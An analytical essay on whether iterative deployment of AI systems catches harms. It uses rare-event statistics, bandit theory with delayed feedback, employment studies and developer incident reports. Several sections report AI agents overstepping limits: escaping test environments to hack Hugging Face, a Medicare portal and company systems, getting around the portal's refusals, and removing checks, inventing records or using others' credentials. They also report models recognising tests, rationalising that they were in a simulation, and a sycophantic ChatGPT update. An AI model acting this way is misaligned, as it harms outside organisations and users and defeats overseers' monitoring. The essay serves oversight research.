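Suppose an AI system causes a serious harm once in every 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it in 100,000. The chance that the trial contains even one case is about 1%, so the developer will probably see none. If the developer then releases the system to the public, who hold 1.2 billion conversations with it each week, about 120 of those will cause the harm. By the rule of three, a trial of that size with no cases rules out only rates above 3 in 100,000, which would mean 36,000 cases a week.

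| Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 30 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1.2 billion | almost certain | 120 |

Only large-scale use reveals a harm this rare, as defenders of iterative deployment would expect. But a small release exposes few people, which limits both the harm and what the developer can learn. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at this rate of harm, the developer must release the system widely enough to expect about three.

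The developer can choose how fast the cases arrive, though, and this is the best argument for staged release. At full scale, the public has 30 million conversations in about four hours. If the developer then needs two weeks to understand and repair the harm, another 240 cases occur in the meantime. With access limited to 10 million conversations a week, it takes three weeks to reach 30 million, and only about two more cases occur during the repair. The developer learns the same thing, but the total is roughly 5 cases instead of more than 240. At 100,000 conversations a week, the total would be about three, but reaching 30 million would take almost six years.

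Gradual release works as error correction only for a limited range of harms. If a harm occurs once in 10 billion conversations, the middle stage will almost certainly miss it. If even three cases are too many, a release of any size is an unacceptable way to detect the harm.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every case. If reviewers recognise one in ten, the developer needs 300 million conversations for a 95% chance of learning about the harm, and should expect 30 cases among them.

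The rule of three also assumes that the trial resembles later use. If a harm occurs only among teenagers in crisis, a million harm-free conversations with staff provide almost no evidence of how often it will occur in public use.

### Harms spread over many people

A rare but dramatic failure attracts attention when it happens, but a harm spread thinly over many people may never do so. Suppose 10 people in 100,000 get an illness each year, and using some AI system raises that figure to 11. Of every 11 users who fall ill, 10 would have fallen ill anyway, and no doctor can tell which one would not have. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing a group that uses the system with a similar group that doesn't.

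The groups have to be very large. Suppose each group contains N person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. The expected numbers of cases are 10N/100,000 and 11N/100,000, a difference of N/100,000. The count of a rare event has a standard deviation of about the square root of its expected value, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(21N/100,000).

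Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no effect. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.80 in all. This gives

N/100,000 = 2.80 × √(21N/100,000), so N = 2.80² × 21 × 100,000 ≈ 16.5 million.

Each group therefore needs roughly 16 million person-years. The groups would have about 1,650 and 1,810 cases, and the finding would depend entirely on the difference of about 160. If the system instead doubled the rate of illness, about 235,000 person-years in each group would be enough.

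Finding enough users is easy for a system with 800 million of them, which accumulates 16 million person-years in just over a week. At that scale, one extra case per 100,000 users would mean 8,000 more people falling ill every year.

A good comparison group is hard to find, because people who don't use a popular system tend to differ from its users in age, income, country and health. If their rate of illness is 10% higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the system, that difference is as large as the effect researchers are looking for. A bigger sample doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the two combined. Eventually almost everyone may use some AI system, leaving no unexposed group.

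Staged release could provide a comparison group for a while, if the developer chose early users by lottery and researchers followed both the people who were chosen and those who weren't. But those who weren't chosen could use a rival's system, and the developer would need health records that it doesn't normally have.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's figures on mental health show what a developer can learn from use and the limits of that learning. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million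 users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) points out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is over a million people.

These numbers are sensitive to detector errors and changes in method. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users have psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 69 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 100 people by mistake, so most of its alarms will be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these. A diffuse harm would show up as a slow rise, but a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% might come entirely from a new version of the detector.

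Even perfect figures on how many users are in distress would not show whether ChatGPT made these people worse, helped them, or was simply where they wrote about their distress. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every society. Its record of each user ends when the conversation does, and it has no comparable group of non-users.

OpenAI could study how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad responses, then retrained the model. By its own estimate, bad responses became 65% to 80% less common, depending on the area. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests for future models. This supports the defenders' premise, because a developer used real conversations to correct faults in its system's responses. Some such faults are easy to notice without statistics, as when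 a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. But OpenAI would need a comparison group to learn whether regular use makes people more or less likely to reach a crisis.

### The dispute over young workers

Employment should be easier to study than mental health, because governments and payroll companies count jobs. But an AI system can affect employment without making a mistake in any conversation. A system that writes good code for an experienced programmer has done what its user wanted. If the programmer's firm then hires one fewer beginner, the person who loses out may never have used the system and doesn't appear in its logs. People can disagree about whether to call that a failure, but they need to know it is happening before they can decide how to respond.

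Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such an effect in records from ADP, a large American payroll company, using a main sample of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

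The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear in the same way where AI mostly assists workers. We would expect both patterns if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work deserves much of the blame. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners from a distance, and beginners learn more slowly without colleagues nearby, so a firm that goes remote has reason to prefer experienced staff. Occupations more open to remote work also tend to be more exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only AI exposure may therefore count the effect of remote work as an effect of AI.

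They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In one version of the analysis, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points more in occupations with one standard deviation more AI exposure. When they added remote work to the same model, this figure dropped to 0.41, while the figure for remote work fell much less, from 1.69 to 1.42. They also found that employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted towards experienced workers, but the study had no equivalent measure of which employers had adopted AI. They don't claim to have ruled out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

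Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding the same measure of remote work to their analysis. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 18% to 15%. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and their data provider inferred seniority from job titles and work histories. The ADP records, by contrast, give workers' ages.

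Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than adjusting for remote work does. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9%. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge people gain through formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The Stanford paper treats the two figures as the ends of a range. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was also much larger in the ADP data (13%) than in a national survey (2%, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero).

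According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, but the Stanford estimate hardly changes after accounting for them. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from AI exposure. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming observes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He thinks remote work may have prepared the way for AI by putting routine office tasks into a form a machine could read. If so, the two causes worked together, and it may be impossible to separate how much of the decline each one caused.

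The decline began early, which favours remote work as the explanation. Its continuation fits AI somewhat better, since the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after most firms had settled their remote-work policies. However, firms may also have been slow to adjust their hiring to remote work. More records of the same kind may not show which explanation is right, because both measures of exposure vary only between occupations. Data on millions of workers therefore compare only about 600 occupations, many of which rank high on both measures or low on both.

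After more than three years, economists still disagree about the cause of this 19% gap, even though it is in one of the best-measured parts of life. Deployment may produce no usable signal about smaller effects on things that nobody measures regularly, such as people's patience or their willingness to check a claim.

### When correction hides the problem

People can also miss a failure they are looking directly at. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argued that trial and error is likely to fail in this way for advanced AI. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. If that process is enough to make AI safe, he reasons, humanity probably survives anyway, so safety researchers should mostly prepare for the cases where it isn't. Two familiar cases are a sudden jump in capability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive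 its overseers. Wentworth thinks some simpler breakdowns need fewer special conditions.

In one of his examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software stop reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same problems as before, and nobody at the company sees what needs fixing.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, has the same flaw. It rewards whatever looks good to the rater. He mentions an experiment in which a neural network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball, so that a human observer thought the hand had grasped it. He accepts that such training fixes some problems in the short term, but expects it to make the remaining ones much harder to see.

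A developer can miss faults, and its corrections can hide faults instead of repairing them. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which the developer can see 50, and 80% of the visible faults disappear from its view in each of two rounds of correction, leaving 2. If the other 48 were really repaired, 52 faults remain, 50 of which the developer can't see. The system is much better than before, though not nearly as good as it looks. If instead a quarter of those 48 "repairs" only made the system fail less noticeably, 64 faults remain, and the developer still sees 2. It can't tell from its own count which of these has happened.

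To tell the difference, a developer needs a check that played no part in the training. In its work on distressed users, OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of good and bad responses to train the model and to track its improvement, so any kind of bad response that the definitions overlooked would have gone undetected in both. Clinicians provided a partial check. They compared the new model's responses to difficult conversations with those of an older model, GPT-4o, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new one. The improvement seems real, although some of the clinicians who advised OpenAI had also helped to write the ideal responses. The clinicians who compared the models agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts don't always recognise the same failures.

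Wentworth also describes failures that nobody thinks to look for. In one example, someone asks an AI for a simple fusion generator that can power a house, builds it and finds that it works perfectly. They share the plans, and people later discover that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. Testing missed this because the builder had only asked whether the generator produced power. An AI could suggest better questions, but people without the relevant knowledge may be unable to check its answers.

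His most general argument comes from Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. One can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is quick and easy to measure. It is harder to learn how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because we have no simple way to measure success. A system trained on what people can measure may become steadily better at persuasion while everyone believes it is becoming more helpful.

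### Whether iteration works by degrees

Readers of Wentworth's post objected that he treats trial and error as either working or failing. One commenter proposed a continuous scale instead, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Human feedback fixes some faults and hides others, so it may move us up the scale, but whether that is enough depends on where the threshold lies. Finding particular failures early may also help researchers develop better methods.

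Wentworth answered that companies will do the easy iteration anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix what they notice. He argued that extra safety research of the same kind matters only if ordinary correction is slightly too weak, which he thinks is unlikely. He also put the probability that relying on trial and error will fail for AGI close to 1. The commenter replied that the arguments in the post can't justify such confidence, and that Christiano himself considers the measurement problem far less decisive.

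The commenter is right that Wentworth is too confident. His examples establish that hidden failures exist and that careless correction can add to them, but not that they are numerous or serious enough to make success nearly impossible. His point about companies is still a problem for defenders of iterative deployment. They need it to catch the failures that would otherwise cause serious harm, and if it mostly catches those that annoy customers, its record of repairs will overstate how much it improves safety.

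Another reader replied, more practically, that researchers can often recast a problem so that it becomes testable. One example is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Researchers have stated this problem precisely enough to propose solutions for toy cases and look for counterexamples, even though it seems hopeless to study by trial and error. The answer in the discussion was that making hidden things visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and the main reason to value interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. On this view, part of safety research is enlarging the set of failures that use can reveal.

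### What developers can see in real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes several of the same difficulties in the company's own monitoring, which looks for misbehaviour while its models do real work inside the company. In one case, a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this also covered security notifications and disabled the alerts. A test designer would probably not have thought of that situation, so the case supports the defenders of iterative deployment.

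But OpenAI lists reasons why this kind of observation is incomplete. Its monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and its own researchers may ask different things of a model than other users will. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. In bandit terms, the developer stops the round before seeing the full payoff. It has good reason to do so, but a developer with strong safeguards may know less about its model than one that took more risk. OpenAI does not estimate how many failures its monitors miss.

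Tests before release can't be counted on to reveal these failures, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly the habit of reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave. Here the tests overstated misbehaviour, but they could understate it for other behaviours or for later models, which OpenAI expects to be better at spotting artificial situations.

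One remedy is to replay past conversations with a new model. OpenAI removes identifying details and has the new model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, using the original records and a snapshot of the files. This partly avoids the trade-off that makes small releases uninformative. A developer could in principle replay 30 million conversations and have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure without exposing any user to it.

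A developer that replays recorded conversations would still have to pick a rare failure out of the results. If the failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a monitor that raised a false alarm once in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. OpenAI adds that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can reveal to the model that the situation is artificial, which is also a problem with tests. Replay also does little to detect diffuse harms, because a recorded conversation doesn't include its effect on the user's health or on someone else's job.

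OpenAI's other remedy is adversarial auditing, in which it gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change the task or the environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and turns them into regular tests. Auditing also lets OpenAI provoke failures that would be too dangerous to wait for in real use, and check whether its safeguards would contain them.

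Because auditors deliberately search for failures, they can find some in days that ordinary use might not produce for years. But their search isn't a random sample of real use, so their results don't show how often a failure occurs in practice. A failure that an auditor provoked after a thousand attempts may be common in practice or may never occur. The rule of three doesn't apply if they find nothing, for the same reason. The tests built from their findings can also become frozen proxies.

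Monitoring and auditing are more informative together because each offers a rough check on what the other misses. Suppose monitors find 40 kinds of failure, auditors find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The auditors then found half of the failures that the monitors found. If they also found half of all failures, there are about 60 in total, and both methods have missed about 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate depends on the two methods being independent. If both overlook the same subtle failures, as Wentworth would expect, the true number is higher.

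## Failures noticed late

A developer may release several more systems before it learns what the first one did, so the defenders' second premise, that people notice failures in time, may not hold. How much late payoffs harm a bandit learner's performance depends on whether the arms stay the same while it waits.

### What delay costs a bandit learner

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies learners whose payoffs arrive late. For instance, a website has to pick adverts for new visitors before the click data from earlier visitors arrives. The most important quantity in the paper's results is G*, the largest number of choices awaiting their payoffs at any one time. If every payoff arrives τ rounds late, G* is τ.

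Suppose first that each arm's average payoff is stable. UCB1 then needs only one adjustment, which is to calculate its scores from the payoffs that have arrived so far. Joulani and colleagues proved that its average regret over n rounds is at most

Σ [8 ln n / Δᵢ + 3.5 Δᵢ] + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ*].

Both sums run over the bad arms. Δᵢ is the gap of arm i, and E[Gᵢ*] is the average, over many runs, of the largest number of payoffs outstanding at once for that arm. The first sum is almost the same as the limit without delay. The second is the loss added by delay, because each choice the learner makes before the outstanding payoffs arrive loses at most the gap.

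In the earlier example with a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, UCB1 lost at most about 247. If every payoff arrives 100 rounds late, that limit rises by 0.3 × 100 = 30, to about 277. The delay adds the same 30 to a run of a million rounds, so it matters less in longer runs. Individual delays may be extremely long, provided the average is finite.

Delay costs more when payoffs are adversarial, which means that they can change from round to round as if an opponent were choosing them. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learner. After a copy makes a choice, it waits for the payoff while another copy makes the next choice. With a constant delay of τ rounds this takes τ + 1 copies, and each one handles its own share of the rounds without ever experiencing a delay. If f(n) is the regret limit for one ordinary learner over n rounds, the limit for all the copies together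 is

(τ + 1) × f(n / (τ + 1)).

For many bandit algorithms f(n) grows roughly as √n, so the formula gives a limit √(τ + 1) times the one without delay. A delay of 3 rounds doubles the limit and a delay of 99 rounds multiplies it by ten, no matter how long the run is.

The two results differ because a late payoff from a stable arm is as informative as a prompt one. The learner makes some extra bad choices while it waits, but once the payoffs start arriving it learns at the normal rate. With adversarial payoffs, a late result may be out of date. If the payoffs change every τ + 1 rounds, the learner gets its first result from each period just as the period ends. Joulani and colleagues could not prove that every bandit algorithm must incur this multiplied regret, although they believed the contrast between adding and multiplying was correct.

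The result for stable payoffs also assumes that the length of a delay does not depend on whether the payoff is good or bad. That is often false of AI systems, whose benefits tend to appear at once while many of their harms appear later. Suppose each use of a system brings an immediate benefit of 1, and one use in ten also causes 20 units of harm that appear a year later. The true average payoff is 1 − 2 = −1, but for the first year the developer observes an average of +1, and more use during that year makes the developer more confident in this wrong estimate.

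### Releases made before the first result

If a harm takes L months to surface and a developer releases a new system every m months, the developer releases about L/m systems before learning of the harm caused by the first. If the harm takes a year to surface and releases are three months apart, four systems are in use before anyone learns what was wrong with the first.

OpenAI released its main models faster than that. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol by the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. That is six models in 13 months, or about one every 2.6 months, not counting smaller updates. A fault in GPT-5 that took six months to notice would have been found in February 2026, when two successors were in use. With a lag of a year, L/m is about 4.6, and the fault would have been found a few weeks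 before Astra's release. Economists are still arguing about AI's effect on young workers' jobs more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and at this pace three years is about 14 releases.

How much the delay matters depends on which of the two bandit results fits better. If successive models resemble one another, a late lesson about GPT-5 still applies to Astra, and the only harm from the delay is what happens in the meantime. Fraudsters and hackers are closer to the adversarial case, since they change their methods when a developer blocks them. A defence based on last year's attacks may therefore protect against very little. Old lessons can also become obsolete if models grow more capable during the delay.

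The harm done in the meantime can be large even in the stable case. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, an eight-week lag means the developer doesn't yet know about the harms in nearly 10 billion conversations. In the theorem, this is a one-off loss that becomes negligible over a long enough run, but a longer run doesn't reduce the harm to the people affected.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows where delays in noticing failures arise. On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. It had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics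 portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

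OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to detect the harm, because it wasn't looking, and then chose to wait another four before disclosing it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked investigators to examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

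The last delay, from disclosure to correction, was short by comparison. Services Australia was already working on repairs while it checked OpenAI's claim. But only the agency could repair the portal, and it didn't know about the flaw for about twelve weeks. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. OpenAI could start correcting its agent four weeks before the agency learned of the flaw. The feedback lag from a single incident can thus differ between the parties involved, and it may be longest for the victim.

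Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the search goes back to November 2025, so some of the incidents it finds could be almost a year old.

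Australia is considering a law that would make developers report such incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. The law would shorten the delay between detection and disclosure, which is otherwise up to the developer. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. The law would do little about the longer delay before detection, though, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

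### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic was just as slow to detect its own incidents but much faster to disclose them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Three models broke into the systems of real organisations.

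Claude Opus 4.7 extracted passwords and other credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before an automatic security check removed it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

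The earliest of these incidents dates from April. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to start looking for them on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

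| Delay | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to detection | nearly 8 weeks | about 3 months for the earliest |
| Detection to disclosure | about 4 weeks | 3 days to those affected, 6 to the public |
| Disclosure to correction | agency confirmed the flaw in 5 days, with repairs under way | evaluations stopped before disclosure |

Once it looked, Anthropic found in two days what it had missed for three months, so the difficulty of the search explains very little of the delay. This partly supports defenders of iterative deployment, because a developer can shorten a delay that comes from not looking. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. One developer's published failure also led another to find its own, the kind of shared learning defenders hope for.

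In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had hacked outside systems in January. CNA reports that the July review overlooked a set of test sessions and that Anthropic discovered the incident only in August, about seven months later. In the meantime, three other models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic later found the same two faults, to varying degrees, across the incidents. The models explained away evidence that they were on the live internet, and they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic could have started to correct both faults in January if it had noticed the first breach.

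These breaches all happened in tests the developers had ordered themselves, not in public use, which makes the delays more worrying. The developers could read what their models had done, and each breach was a distinct event that an expert would recognise immediately. If a developer needs two to seven months to notice a break-in recorded in its own files, we should expect it to take longer to notice diffuse harms, which its files don't record.

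### Collingridge's dilemma

Late detection matters partly because technologies usually become harder to change as they age, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have arranged themselves around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People then rebuilt cities for cars before they understood how cars would affect those cities.

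Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and prefer technologies that they could correct quickly and cheaply after discovering one. His advice is close to the case for iterative deployment, but it supports that case only if correction is still cheap when the harm appears.

Software that runs on the developer's own computers meets this condition better than cars did. The developer can replace a faulty model for every user within hours, and if it discovers the fault within a few weeks, it can usually go back to the previous version. After a longer lag, the previous version may have the same fault. If a fault entered with GPT-5 and was discovered a year later, OpenAI would have had to either go back past at least four models, giving up every improvement since, or repair the current one.

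Users' dependence also grows during the lag. Suppose the number of firms that rely on a system doubles every six months. If a harm takes a year to surface, four times as many firms have to adjust as at the start, and each has probably become more dependent. A firm that has rewritten its procedures around a model, and no longer employs the people who used to do the work, can't quickly return to its old procedures, even if the developer can quickly restore an earlier model. The firm may therefore ask the developer to leave the faulty model running.

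In the Medicare incident, the portal also needed correcting. Information Age describes it as a legacy system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. OpenAI can retrain an agent much faster than governments and businesses can replace their old websites. A new AI system that is easy to change can therefore still expose weaknesses in entrenched older technology.

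Once a model's weights are published, as GPT-2's were, the developer cannot roll back the release, even if it notices a failure within a day. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has good reason to run the model on its own computers first, for at least as long as the harms it worries about usually take to appear.

### Early indicators

Defenders can reply that a developer needn't wait for harm and can instead watch for behaviour that tends to come before it, as airlines study near misses as well as crashes. The Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. A monitor that alerted staff whenever an agent kept trying after a refusal might have cut the eight weeks to minutes. In the calculation above, a good indicator lets the developer replace L, the time the harm takes to surface, with the much shorter time the indicator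 takes to appear.

This is a strong reply for sharp harms such as break-ins, but an indicator is a proxy for the harm, and it helps only while the two rise and fall together. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs improved the indicator, but when researchers finally ran a large trial, patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

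Anthropic's incidents show how an indicator can work for one model and fail for the next. If Anthropic had searched its logs for runs in which the model concluded that its target was real, it would have caught Opus 4.7, which recognised this in all four of the runs that attacked the first company and carried on anyway. The same search could easily have missed Mythos 5, which considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A record of network traffic leaving the test environment would have exposed both, since it doesn't depend on what the model believes. Indicators that measure something close to the harm will probably be more reliable when the model changes.

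As with the error dashboard in Wentworth's example, a developer can also break an indicator by using it. If the developer trains a model to stop persisting after refusals, the model may only learn to look for routes that don't begin with a refusal. To check, the developer has to compare the indicator with the harm it is supposed to predict, which takes the full L months for a slow harm. A developer with a one-year lag and a release every three months can react to its indicator within days, but its evidence that the indicator works comes from about four models ago.

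## Whether noticed failures are corrected

The defenders' third premise is that someone corrects the failures people notice. A developer that notices a fault in time can still leave it alone, or repair it so narrowly that it comes back. OpenAI corrected a failure very quickly in April 2025, but in 2026 its agents got out of closed environments more than once.

### The flattering update of April 2025

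On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's usual tests. None of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

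A bigger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. Suppose 70% of users approve of the old version's answers and 71% approve of the new one's. With a million ratings for each version, the difference is about 15 times its standard error, so users almost certainly prefer the new version. But the ratings would be the same whether users prefer it for better answers or for more flattery.

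User feedback was also part of the cause, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It then decided to launch the model because of similar ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

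The correction was fast, and the whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly cite this case, because within three days ordinary use exposed a fault that the tests and the small trial had missed. But it was an easy case, since anyone chatting with the model could see the fault, the previous version was still available, and OpenAI lost very little by going back to it.

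OpenAI also changed how it approves launches. It said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if users' ratings were good. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The most useful change was probably giving more weight to testers' judgement, because the testers had noticed the problem and OpenAI had overruled them.

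It is less clear whether OpenAI has corrected the tendency itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT's behaviour by November 2026. The states claim that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. No court has yet tested these claims, and some of the conversations at issue may predate OpenAI's later work with clinicians.

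### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on two models, one of them unreleased, when agents built on them escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It published its encouraging account of correcting its long-running model the same day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

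Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the trouble began two months earlier, when models in training discovered how to reach the internet without permission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of trouble, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a case of a noticed failure going uncorrected only if OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them.

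On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and later reported that the hold had lasted until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

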